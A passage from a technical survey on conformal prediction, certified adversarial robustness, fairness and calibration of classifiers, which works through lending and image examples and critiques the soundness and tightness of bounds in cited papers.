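Separate thresholds often make sets larger. For the ordinary CLIP model on Waterbirds, the average set in the worst group grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, and the overall average from 0.98 to 1.21. Waterbirds has only two labels, so a set containing both doesn't narrow down the answer. The best group-robust training method reduced the worst group's average to 1.16. In five of the six settings, the best such method gave smaller sets than ordinary training.

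The thresholds also depend on knowing each image's attribute. When Octadion and colleagues predicted the attribute from the image instead, worst-group coverage changed by at most 2 points in 30 of 34 combinations of setting and training method. The largest change was 5.1 points. With another type of conformal score, the change was at most 2 points in 25 of the 34 combinations. The predictor still needs training images with known attributes. Octadion and colleagues also warn that the law may forbid inferring a sensitive attribute about individuals, even if the inference is accurate.

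### Learning which groups need protection

A developer may not know which groups the model serves badly. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, train a neural network to find them. The network compresses each calibration example's features into a short code and uses it to estimate the probability that the example belongs to a poorly covered group. The network is trained to find the group with the lowest coverage, subject to a minimum group size. The method then draws several groups at random from these probabilities and computes a threshold for each. The prediction for a new person includes every label allowed by any of these thresholds or by the ordinary one.

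Xu and colleagues tested this on artificial psychiatric records with six possible diagnoses. Diagnosis was harder for people who were either "red" and female or "blue" and male, a group that can't be identified from colour or gender alone. Only the new method reached 90% coverage in this group at every sample size. An earlier method, given the correct number of relevant features, reached 90% with 500 examples but produced much larger prediction sets. The new method also reached 90% on 12,960 nursery-school applications after the researchers added noise to one group's labels.

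The proof is less secure than the results because the method learns the groups from the same people whose conformal scores set the thresholds. It selects calibration examples partly because the model got them wrong, and it can't select new people that way, so the ranking argument no longer applies directly. This probably makes the threshold too high and the sets larger than necessary. Choosing the groups on separate data would remove the problem.

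Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, propose another method that avoids calibrating within predefined groups. They prove that it keeps the standard coverage guarantee, and their experiments show smaller gaps between subgroups.

### Extending coverage to perturbed inputs

An attacker who alters new inputs but not the calibration data breaks exchangeability. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that imperceptible perturbations can drastically reduce coverage. The conformal version of randomized smoothing addresses this by averaging a label's conformal score over many noisy copies of the input, because this average can change only slowly as the input changes.

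*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes the original method by Gendler and colleagues, which passes the average through $\Psi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can change the result by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$, so raising the threshold by that amount preserves coverage.

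Suppose the lender's conformal scores for group $a$ are such averages, with $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.125$. The threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.25 after the transformation. Adding $\varepsilon/\sigma=0.25$ gives 0.50, which corresponds to an average score of 0.69. The sets now include every label with an average probability of at least 31%, instead of 40%. An applicant with a 65% probability of repaying used to get {repay} and now gets both labels. If an applicant's original set contained the true label, the larger set will still contain it after any perturbation within the limit.

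In practice, a finite number of noisy copies gives only an estimate of the average. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), a later version that corrects for the estimation error often produces trivial prediction sets. That paper instead uses verification software to bound the network's outputs. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks with a limited Lipschitz constant and applies the method to datasets as large as ImageNet.

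These results support training for robustness before adding coverage, since a less sensitive model needs a smaller threshold increase. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, likewise found that adversarial training produced smaller prediction sets. Their method sets the threshold on attacked examples, so coverage depends on how strong the calibration attack is compared with the real one.

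### A cheaper certificate that holds on average

Standard randomized smoothing can need thousands of passes through a network for every input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of this work with a test that takes little compute. The test adds noise to the input once and certifies the prediction if the model's probability for the predicted label exceeds a threshold.

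To set the threshold, they run the expensive certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. A false approval occurs when the cheap test certifies a prediction that an attacker has changed, which is possible only for images that the expensive certificate rejects. They therefore choose the lowest threshold at which the cheap test rarely approves such images. Since an attacker can also make approval more likely, the permitted share is lower than the target rate $\alpha$. For an attack of length $r$ it is

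$$\Psi\bigl(\Psi^{-1}(\alpha)-r/\sigma\bigr).$$

With $\alpha=5\%$ and $\sigma=0.5$, this is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 but only 0.08% at 0.75. The calculation counts the new image as a possible failure, so with 500 calibration images the estimated share can't fall below 1/501, or 0.2%. This is presumably why the basic method has no results at a radius of 0.75. A version whose calibration step takes much more computation does have results there.

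On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, standard smoothing certified 70.1% of images at a radius of 0.14, using 2,000 passes per image. The faster test certified 56.1% with 51 passes per image, 50 of them to determine the label. At a radius of 0.5, standard smoothing certified 54.7% and the faster test 29.0%.

The faster test gives a weaker guarantee than standard smoothing, which certifies each input individually, apart from a small chance of estimation error. The faster test guarantees only that false approvals make up at most 5% of all inputs on average. The guarantee would therefore hold even if every prediction for a group making up 5% of inputs were a false approval, as long as there were none elsewhere. Because the limit is a share of all inputs, not just approved ones, up to 17% of approvals could be false if the test approves 29% of inputs. The measured rate of false approvals at that radius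 was much lower, at 0.26% of inputs, or about 1% of approvals.

### How much data each group needs

The 90% in a group's guarantee is an average over the calibration samples a developer could have drawn. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 examples, actual coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%. By the same formula, a group with 50 examples has an 11% chance of coverage below 85%. With ten such groups, there is about a 70% chance that at least one falls below 85%. The same effect explains why worst-group coverage in the study by Octadion and colleagues remained slightly below 90% even with separate thresholds. With fewer than nine examples, the threshold would fall beyond the end of the list, so a valid set must include every label.

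*Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) notes that covering every combination of attributes multiplies the number of groups with each attribute added. Five attributes with four values each give 1,024 groups, which would need about a million examples at 1,000 per group. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) provides coverage for overlapping groups, so a developer could protect the 20 groups defined by a single value instead of all 1,024 combinations.

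*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited Alzheimer's disease predictions and found that separate calibration can do worse than a shared threshold. Separate calibration left coverage too low in 71% of high-risk subgroups, compared with 44% for the shared threshold. In one rare subgroup, its prediction band was a fifth as wide as the shared band and missed the true values.

### Adding up the failures

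If one guarantee fails for at most 5% of people and another for at most 10%, both hold for at least 85%, whether or not the failures are related. But the percentages have to refer to the same people. Suppose a lender combines 90% coverage within each group with the certificate whose 5% limit applies to the whole population. If all the false approvals fell in a group that makes up 20% of applicants, they could affect 25% of that group, and the combined failure rate could reach 35%. In a group that makes up 5% of applicants, false approvals could affect everyone, so the combination guarantees nothing for that group.

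Errors in estimating a certificate also add to the total chance of error. Zargarbashi and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of error in the computationally demanding certificate, which raises their total from 5% to 5.1%. A Lipschitz certificate holds with certainty if the software computes it correctly, so it adds nothing to the total.

### When one step changes another

The order of the steps matters. Temperature scaling leaves the certified radius unchanged, and setting conformal thresholds changes neither the radius nor the probabilities. A lender can therefore train the model, then fit the temperature on one part of the held-out data, then set the thresholds on another. Changing the temperature later also changes the conformal scores, so coverage may drop below the target until the lender recomputes the thresholds. Smoothing in effect creates a new classifier, so the lender has to check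 calibration again.

A valid robustness certificate may also cover only the predicted label when the decision depends on the prediction set. Suppose a certificate proves that no small perturbation can change an applicant's predicted label from "repay", and the prediction set includes every label with a probability above 40%. If the applicant's probability of repaying is 62%, the set is {repay}. A perturbation that lowers this probability to 58% leaves the predicted label unchanged but adds "default", now at 42%, to the set. A lender that approves only applicants with the set {repay} would then refuse the loan.

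Separate thresholds create another weakness if the lender predicts group membership from features that applicants can alter. In the earlier example, an applicant from group $b$ with a 78% probability of repaying gets a set containing both labels. If the applicant can get the system to assign them to group $a$, the set becomes {repay} even if the probability stays the same.

### Robust coverage within each group

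Most robust conformal methods guarantee coverage only for the whole population, and *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that coverage for some groups can still fall below the target. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) guarantees coverage for each of several populations, but its theorem doesn't involve altered inputs.

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, prove both together. They study people who change their own data to influence a model, such as spammers who reword their emails. For each calibration example, their method computes the highest conformal score that any permitted alteration could produce. It then sets a separate threshold for each group from these worst-case scores. For every group $G_j$, the theorem guarantees

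$$P\bigl(Y\in C(\Delta(X))\ \text{for every permitted alteration }\Delta\;\big|\;X\in G_j\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The proof is the same ranking argument as before, applied to worst-case scores. The smoothing method should also combine with separate thresholds, because it ensures that no individual loses the true label, so no group's coverage can fall.

The developer has to specify the permitted alterations in advance, and these alterations can't depend on the final threshold. The worst-case scores must be exact or too high. The proof uses the threshold for each person's true group, so the lender needs a record of group membership that applicants can't alter. The theorem guarantees only coverage, not calibrated probabilities or equal approval rates.

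Csillag and colleagues also bound how far coverage can fall with a particular calibration sample. If each of ten groups has 1,000 examples and the target is 90%, applying their bound to every group gives coverage of at least 85% in all ten at once, with 95% confidence.

Their experiments measure coverage only for the whole population. On spam detection, with a target of 90%, altered emails reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 15%, but the new method achieved 91%. However, its sets contained an average of 1.06 more labels than those of ordinary conformal prediction. The task has only two labels, so nearly every set probably contained both. When they retrained the model on altered data before applying the new method, it achieved 90% coverage with sets only 0.38 labels larger than those of ordinary conformal prediction.

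## Whether a proof of one property carries over to the others

Proving each property separately takes a new computation and often new data. Developers could save much of this work if a proof of one property also established another. Robustness and individual fairness are the most promising pair, because both limit how much a model's outputs may differ for similar inputs.

### From robustness to individual fairness

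Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues define it, requires that two people's outcome probabilities differ by at most the distance $d$ between them. It differs from a robustness certificate mainly in what counts as similar. Two loan applicants who differ only in ethnicity should count as similar, but changing that entry on the form can alter the input much more than any perturbation the certificate covers.

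Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, gave one definition for both properties. For every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$, they require

$$x\sim x'\ \text{ and }\ \text{confidence}(x)>\kappa\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{label}(x)=\text{label}(x').$$

For robustness, $x\sim x'$ means that all categorical features are the same and each numerical feature differs by at most a fixed tolerance. For fairness, it means that the sensitive attributes differ and everything else matches within the tolerance. The threshold $\kappa$ exempts uncertain predictions, since any network that predicts both labels has to switch between them somewhere. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses a similar definition and treats robustness as fairness with an empty list of sensitive attributes.

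To check robustness or fairness, Athavale and colleagues run two copies of the network and have a solver search for a pair of inputs that violates the property's definition. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the property holds for all inputs. The same software can check both properties, but a proof of one doesn't establish the other. They proved that a network trained on the Compas data was robust whenever its confidence exceeded 50%. But even at a confidence threshold of 99%, the solver found pairs of defendants who differed in ethnicity and got different predictions. It proved fairness only at a threshold of 99.9%, after almost three hours, for a network with at most 50 neurons.

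Even that proof may not cover the real network, because the solver replaces softmax with an approximation made of straight lines. With two classes and the precision used, the theorem requires the threshold for the approximated network to be 1 percentage point lower than for the real one. The 99.9% result therefore covers the real network only if the solver used a threshold of 98.9%. With ten classes, the threshold must be 51 percentage points lower.

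Another approach is to run an ordinary robustness verifier on each person's data. Zhang and Sun (2025) explain in *Correct-By-Construction* that this gives only local fairness, because the verifier covers a small region around one person's non-sensitive features. Making the region large rarely works, and checking every possible person is much harder. In a study they cite, the verifier found violations in 19 of 25 classifiers and reached no decision on the other 6.

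Zhang and Sun start with a fair network and keep it fair during training. They set the initial weights to tiny random values, such as ±0.000045, so that a verifier can easily prove the untrained network fair. They then train it with randomized response, a survey technique that scrambles sensitive answers, and prove that the updates preserve fairness for all inputs.

But their definition requires only that the decision stay the same when only the sensitive attributes change, so a lender could also satisfy it by deleting those attributes from the form and retraining. Neither method stops a network from using a postcode as a substitute for ethnicity. The distance $d$ in Dwork and colleagues' definition could prevent this if someone were willing to specify it so that people from different postcodes count as similar.

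Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, repair a network that is already trained, and also allow small differences in the non-sensitive features. Their method, ProF, uses interval bound propagation, a standard robustness tool that computes the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. In their small example, the score is

$$1-0.1\,\bigl[\max(0,\,x_1+6x_2)+\max(0,\,x_1-6x_2)\bigr],$$

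where $x_1$ is a protected attribute between 0 and 8, and $x_2$ may vary by 1. A person with the values $(4,0)$ scores 0.2 and gets a positive decision. A similar person with the values $(8,1)$ scores $-0.6$ and gets a negative one.

ProF first adjusts the earlier layers to narrow the intervals. It then solves an optimization problem for the last layer so that everyone similar to a given person gets the same label. The proof covers only the people chosen for the repair and those similar to them. Measured unfairness fell by an average of 96% across whole datasets and 93% across the space of possible inputs, compared with 71% and 73% for the best earlier method. The proof does not guarantee these wider reductions.

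*Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) proves that randomized smoothing, a robustness method, can make any classifier individually fair under a distance $D$ that adds up weighted differences between features. The method adds noise $t$ to the input, drawn with a density proportional to $e^{-2D(0,t)}$, and outputs the share of noisy copies that get each label. For two people a distance $d$ apart, the noise densities differ at any point by at most a factor of $c=e^{2d}$. The label probabilities can then differ by at most $(c-1)/(c+1)$, which is never more than $d$. This guarantee is stronger than a set of certified radii, because a certified radius varies from input to input while the same fairness condition applies to all inputs.

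How much accuracy is lost depends on the distance. Suppose a lender wants a yes-or-no attribute to change the approval probability by at most 0.05. With a weighted sum of absolute differences, the noise added to that attribute has a scale of 10, which almost completely hides whether it was 0 or 1. In Yeom and Fredrikson's tests on four datasets, networks smoothed with Gaussian noise were often about as accurate as the originals, but the distances were based on the weights of linear models trained on the same data. If such a model relies heavily on race, its distance also allows large differences by race, so someone still has to judge whether the distance is acceptable. The guarantee also covers only the probabilities, not decisions a lender makes by applying a threshold to them.

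### From individual fairness to demographic parity

Individual fairness doesn't imply demographic parity. Suppose a lender measures the distance between applicants by the difference in their incomes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and approves each applicant with a probability equal to their income. Any two applicants' approval probabilities differ by as much as their incomes do, so the lender is individually fair. But if everyone in group $a$ has an income of 0.7 and everyone in group $b$ has an income of 0.4, the lender approves 70% of group $a$ and 40% of group $b$.

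Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees approximate parity if and only if the groups are close together in Wasserstein distance, which here is 0.3. An individually fair lender can still achieve parity between distant groups, for example by giving everyone the same approval probability, but individual fairness doesn't guarantee it. For distant groups, they propose "fair affirmative action", which imposes parity and treats similar individuals as similarly as possible within that constraint. Parity doesn't imply individual fairness either. A lender that approves every second application in each group achieves parity but treats adjacent applications differently, even when the applicants are similar.

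### From robustness to calibration

A certificate that an attack won't change a model's predicted label still allows the attack to change the model's confidence. Emde and colleagues designed an attack that lowers the probability of the true label as far as possible without changing the prediction. On ImageNet, it raised an ordinary network's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing its accuracy. Adversarial training reduced the damage, but another version of the attack still raised the error from 9.0% to 13.5%. Emde and colleagues point out that a lender that monitors calibration might then withdraw its model, so an attacker could shut down the system without changing any predictions.

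A proof of robustness can be extended to calibration by adding a second certificate, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each confidence under attack. These limits can be used to find the worst possible Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one). Suppose a model makes four predictions with 80% confidence, three of them correct, and an attacker can move each confidence between 70% and 90%. The Brier score is 0.19 before the attack. The worst attack lowers the three correct predictions to 70% and raises the wrong one to 90%, which gives 0.27. Because the attack can't change which predictions are correct, a maximum calculated this way is exact for any given confidence limits.

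The expected calibration error is harder to bound because it depends on how predictions fall into bins. If all four predictions share one bin, the attack just described makes the average confidence 75%, which matches the accuracy, so the error drops from 5% to zero. Raising all four confidences to 90% would increase it to 15%. If a bin boundary lies at 80%, the first attack puts the correct predictions in one bin and the wrong one in another, and the error becomes 45%. An attacker therefore has to choose both a bin and a confidence for every prediction. Emde and colleagues write this as an optimization problem and solve it approximately. The solver may miss the worst case, so they call the result an approximate certificate.

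The expected calibration error is at most the square root of the Brier score, because within each bin the squared gap between accuracy and confidence can't exceed the average squared error. The last column below applies this limit to the best Brier bounds reported for CIFAR-10. Calibration training means adversarial training against attacks on calibration. All figures are percentages.

| Radius | Certified robust accuracy | Approximate certified ECE, ordinary adversarial training | Approximate certified ECE, best calibration training | Strict limit on ECE |
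|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 28.5 |
| 0.20 | 74–78 | 27.8 | 27.1 | 31.9 |
| 0.50 | 56–59 | 49.3 | 41.3 | 44.0 |
| 1.00 | 35–38 | 56.4 | 47.1 | 49.9 |

At radii of 0.2 and above, the strict limit is at most five points higher than the approximate one, so little is lost by using the strict one. But a guarantee that confidence is wrong by no more than 44 points on average has little practical value. The figures also leave out every prediction whose label the method can't certify. Calibration training helped at larger radii, but on ImageNet it made a difference of only 1% to 2%.

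### How sound the CalCErt bound is

CalCErt, the three-term bound of Fillioux and colleagues, works on any trained network without smoothing. For each bin $k$, let $\hat A_k$ and $\hat P_k$ be the accuracy and average confidence on clean data, and let $A_k(\delta)$ and $P_k(\delta)$ be the same quantities under an attack $\delta$. The triangle inequality gives

$$|A_k(\delta)-P_k(\delta)|\le|\hat A_k-\hat P_k|+|A_k(\delta)-\hat A_k|+|\hat P_k-P_k(\delta)| .$$

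The first term on the right is the measured calibration error. CalCErt bounds the second term using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to lie from the true average. For 100 images and a 5% chance of error, this bound is 0.136. CalCErt bounds the third term, the drift in confidence, by $L_kR$, where $L_k$ is the largest gradient at any image in the bin. It also excludes images close enough to the edge of a bin that this drift could move them into another bin.

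The inequality is correct, but the last two bounds both have gaps. The gradient can greatly understate the drift. For example, a score of $\sigma(60x)$ at $x=0.1$ has a confidence of 99.8% and a gradient of 0.148, so the estimated drift at the radius of 0.1 used in the experiments is 1.5 percentage points. But the confidence can drop to 50% within that radius. The estimate is worst where the network is most confident, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. Using the largest gradient in the bin corrects some of this error. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the gradient is only a first-order approximation.

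Hoeffding's inequality covers only sampling error, but the second term also includes accuracy lost to the attack. Suppose a bin contains 100 images for which the network gives its chosen label a probability of 45% and the runner-up 43%, and it classifies 45 of them correctly. If confidence can drift by at most 0.03, the bound is $0+0.136+0.03=0.166$. An attacker can swap the top two labels while barely changing the confidence. If this makes all 45 correct predictions wrong, accuracy drops to zero and the calibration error is about 0.45.

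This second flaw matters less for confident predictions. To change a label, the attacker must first make two labels tie, and at a tie neither can exceed 50%. If confidence could reliably drift by no more than 3 points, a prediction with 90% confidence could never change its label. Accuracy would then stay the same, and Hoeffding's inequality would only have to cover sampling error. A valid Lipschitz constant would therefore repair most of the argument, except in the bins at or below 50%.

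Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound on 11 medical image datasets, with four networks and five kinds of perturbation, including random noise. The coverage of 90% to 99% comes from the eight datasets whose test images resembled the calibration images. On those datasets, two simpler baselines, which use the calibration error measured on perturbed images as the bound, held for less than half of the bins. But the allowance for sampling error should fail at most 5% of the time, so coverage of only 90% suggests that the approximations sometimes fail. Tests on five kinds of perturbation also don't reveal the effect of the worst possible one.

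The high coverage comes partly from loose bounds. For the two smaller vision transformers, the bound differed from the measured error by an average of 32 to 50 percentage points on those eight datasets. If the true error in a bin were 10 points, a fixed guess of 50 would be off by 40 points, about as much as CalCErt's bound. The lowest coverage, 23%, was for the ResNet-18 network under the two strongest attacks on the other three datasets, where the calibration and test images differed. A baseline calibrated on images from the same attacks reached 27% coverage. Under random noise, CalCErt's coverage for this network was 57%.

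CalCErt needs much less computation than Emde and colleagues' method, which ran each image through the network 100,000 times. But only the Brier bound rests on valid certificates for both labels and confidences. That bound describes one set of images, not the population they came from. Hoeffding's inequality would apply properly here, because the worst-case squared errors of separate images are independent and lie between 0 and 1. With 2,000 images, adding 0.027 to the average of these errors would give a bound for the population with 95% confidence, as long as the distribution doesn't shift.

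### From causal structure to several properties

A different kind of link depends on how the data came about. Counterfactual fairness, which *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) introduced, requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, prove that this is equivalent to a different group criterion in each of three situations:

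- **Measurement error:** group membership affects the recorded label but not the true one, for instance because the police record more of one group's crimes. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity.
- **Selection on the label:** both the true label and group membership affect who enters the data, as when sick or wealthy people are more likely to have a laboratory test. The equivalent criterion is equalized odds.
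- **Selection on the predictors:** people enter the data because of their features and their group, as when a bank attracts only certain customers. The equivalent criterion is calibration, in the sense that the same prediction carries the same risk in both groups, whether or not the stated probability is accurate.

Suppose 30% of each group reoffend, but the police record 90% of the offences in group $a$ and 60% in group $b$. The recorded rates are then 27% and 18%. A counterfactually fair model uses only features that group membership doesn't affect. If those features have the same distribution in both groups, so do the predictions, and the model satisfies demographic parity. If the groups are also the same size, the average prediction is 22.5% for both. This matches neither group's recorded rate, but it is the same for both groups, as the true rate is.

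Anthis and Veitch also connect counterfactual fairness to distribution shift. If selection on the predictors caused the link between group and label, the most accurate counterfactually fair model on the biased data is also the most accurate of all models on the unselected population. This is because such selection changes which people appear in the data but not how the relevant features relate to the outcome. For selection on the label, the result also requires the same base rate in both populations. There is no simple equivalent for measurement error, because the model learns from wrong labels. The theorem does not provide a certified radius, because it covers only one particular shift and does not account for an attacker.

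Experiments on the Adult income data tested the theory, using an artificial protected group and adding each kind of bias in turn. In every case, the criterion that the theory matches to the bias held almost exactly, with gaps of at most 0.4 percentage points, while the other two criteria had gaps of 8 to 82 points. On the unbiased data, the counterfactually fair model was 1.7 points more accurate than an ordinary model after measurement error, 1.0 point more accurate after selection on the label, and no more accurate after selection on the predictors. Removing the group from the inputs gave nearly the same accuracy as the counterfactually fair model after either kind of selection, and 0.9 points less after measurement error.

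The equivalences hold only under strong assumptions. Group membership must have no common cause with the features or the label, and its link to the label must be "purely spurious", meaning that neither affects the other. Faithfulness must also hold, meaning that no causal effects cancel out exactly.

A dispute over a simpler claim shows why faithfulness matters. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argued that any algorithm satisfying either counterfactual fairness or demographic parity also satisfies the other, or can after a trivial change. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives a counterexample. Suppose a lender scores applicants by how many standard deviations their savings lie above their own group's average. If savings follow a bell curve in each group, the scores have the same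 distribution in both, so parity holds. An applicant from group $a$ with a score of 1 would have had different savings as a member of group $b$. If the correlation between actual and counterfactual savings is 0.5, the applicant's expected score in group $b$ is 0.5. The score is certain to stay at 1, as counterfactual fairness requires, only if the correlation is 1, and no data can reveal this correlation because nobody belongs to both groups.

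Silva's lender achieves parity by making two effects of group membership cancel, which the faithfulness assumption rules out. This is a serious problem for Anthis and Veitch's suggestion that developers enforce counterfactual fairness with existing tools for group fairness, because a training penalty on the parity gap may push a model toward such a cancellation.

The opposite implication is more useful. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in its model of university admissions, counterfactual fairness implies parity if there is no confounding (hidden common causes). A clear violation of parity would then rule out counterfactual fairness, although parity wouldn't confirm it. Silva notes that this implication fails in other causal structures, for example when the model uses features that are associated with group membership but not caused by it.

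### Whether the bounds are tight enough to use

A valid conversion is useful only if it gives an informative number. Fillioux and colleagues call products of spectral norms "notoriously loose". Suppose one layer triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and the next triples the second and leaves the first unchanged. Each has a spectral norm of 3, so the product is 9, but together they only triple every vector. After ten alternating layers, the product is 59,049, while the true Lipschitz constant is 243. Interval bounds have a similar weakness. In the ProF example, the computed minimum score is $-1.8$ although the true minimum is $-0.6$, because the method assumes that both terms in the brackets can reach their maximum of 14 at once. Semidefinite programming, a more precise form of optimization, gives tighter Lipschitz bounds but is too slow for modern networks.

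A loose constant weakens a robustness certificate but can make a fairness or calibration bound meaningless, as happened with FairZK. The lender's network has a true constant of 3, a certified radius of 0.2 and a limit of 0.3 on the gap between the groups' mean scores. If the computed constant is 40 times too high, the radius shrinks to 0.005, which is small but still valid. The limit on the gap rises to 12, which rules nothing out because the gap can't exceed 1. Networks built to have a small constant reduce the problem, but post-hoc methods such as CalCErt have to work with the network they are given.

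Even a tight certificate may offer less protection than users expect. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate proves only that the label is stable, so an input that an attacker has already altered can also have one. Anyone who can see the certificates also learns where attacks can't succeed, which helps them search elsewhere.

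The type of distance matters as well. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker can change all of them, a guarantee with a Euclidean radius of 36/255 covers changes of only up to $36/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.65$ steps per number on the 255-step brightness scale. Standard attacks of this kind change each number by up to 8 steps. Rotating an image can change most of its pixels by far more than any certificate covers, although a viewer would still recognize it.

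Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other defences. Their objection is weaker when users know how far an attacker can move an input, though in practice nobody can be sure of that limit. If an input arrives with a certified radius of 0.2 and the attacker can't have moved it by more than 0.1, the original must lie within that radius, so the attack hasn't changed the label.

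## What happens to the other two properties when a model is trained for one

Training a model to be robust could improve or harm its calibration and fairness, even if a proof of robustness establishes nothing about either. Training for fairness could likewise improve or harm robustness and calibration. Experiments have found both improvements and harm, though some of these effects depend on how the researchers measured them.

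### Adversarial training and the weakest class

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) raised the concern that adversarial training helps some classes much more than others. It tested networks on CIFAR-10 images, both unaltered and attacked with PGD, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the loss. With ordinary training, classes had error rates of around 7%, give or take 5 points, on unaltered images and 100% under attack. Adversarial training raised the average error rate on unaltered images to 15.5% and lowered it under attack to 56.4%. For cats, these rates were 32.8% and 82.4%, while for cars they were 6.1% and 34.3%.

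Adversarial training clearly lowered accuracy on unaltered images of cats. Under attack, the ordinary network treated all classes equally only because it got every image wrong. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images from zero to 17.6% for cats and 65.7% for cars, which created a gap of 48 points without making either class worse off under attack.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes across many datasets, architectures and optimizers, which adversarial training seemed to widen. It attributed the gaps partly to classes having similar features. Giving some classes more weight in the loss reduced overall accuracy or robustness. Jin and colleagues' spectral penalty later helped the weakest class with little or no drop in average accuracy, so the size of the trade-off depends partly on the method.

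These gaps are between label classes, not groups of people. In the income experiment by Rivas and Frank, adversarial training alone hardly changed the parity gap on unaltered data.

### Larger class gaps in more robust models

*GF-Score* examines 22 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard that *RobustBench* (2020) introduced. Of these, 17 classify CIFAR-10 images and five classify ImageNet images. Each image gets the score

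$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Bigl(\hat p_y-\max_{j\ne y}\hat p_j,\;0\Bigr),$$

where $\hat p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. If a model gives the correct label 90% and the next one 5%, the score is $1.25\times0.85=1.07$. A misclassified image scores zero. Averaging over the images in a class gives the class score, and the range is the highest class score minus the lowest.

Models with higher average scores had larger ranges, which the paper interprets as a tension between robustness and fairness. Two other measures in the paper, the score of the weakest class and the Gini coefficient, suggest the opposite. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is zero when all classes have the same score. The table shows six of the models.

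| Model | Accuracy under attack | Average score | Weakest class | Range | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most accurate under attack | 82.3% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| CIFAR-10, smallest range | 73.7% | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.111 | 0.194 |
| CIFAR-10, largest range | 72.9% | 0.488 | 0.218 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| CIFAR-10, least accurate under attack | 66.1% | 0.086 | 0.039 | 0.127 | 0.218 |
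| ImageNet, most accurate under attack | 38.1% | 0.545 | 0.009 | 1.231 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet, least accurate under attack | 25.3% | 0.280 | 0.000 | 1.126 | 0.454 |

Across the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the average score has a correlation of about 0.87 with the range, about −0.80 with the Gini coefficient and about 0.96 with the weakest class's score. If two classes' scores rise from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.4, the range doubles, but so does the weaker class's score, and the Gini coefficient doesn't change. The five ImageNet models show the same pattern, and the two that have a class with a score of zero are the least robust.

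The scores also depend on confidence. Dividing all logits by a very small number pushes the score of every correctly classified image towards the maximum of 1.25, even if the image lies next to the decision boundary. The score therefore can't be a certified distance for an individual image, although the paper describes it as one. Differences in confidence may also explain why the CIFAR-10 models with the smallest and largest ranges have nearly the same accuracy under attack, while their average scores differ almost fivefold. When the paper rescales all the models' logits by one common temperature, the lower average rises from 0.105 to 0.173 and the higher one falls from 0.488 to 0.304. The table shows the ranges before this adjustment, so a large range may partly reflect high confidence.

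With 1,000 images per class, the paper's own bound on sampling error in the range is about 0.14, which is more than the smallest range it reports. The paper also has no ordinarily trained models for comparison, so its results can't show that adversarial training caused the gaps. The weakest class was cats in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four, which suggests that visual similarity is a large part of the cause.

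### Whether adversarial training improves calibration

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models from the leaderboard with networks of the same architectures trained without attacks. The robust models were consistently less overconfident, even on unaltered images. The baselines that Chiron and colleagues trained for comparison with LiST seem to contradict this, because the adversarially trained networks had higher calibration errors than the ordinary one. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent. Average confidence is the accuracy plus the signed calibration error, which is positive for an overconfident network. CAAT is a form of adversarial training from research on attacks against confidence.

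| Training | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95 | 97.65 | 4.72 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.99 | 94.62 | 7.67 |
| Adversarial (CAAT) | 88.83 | 97.12 | 8.30 |

The adversarially trained networks were less confident than the ordinary one. PGD training lowered confidence by 3 points but accuracy by 6, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew.

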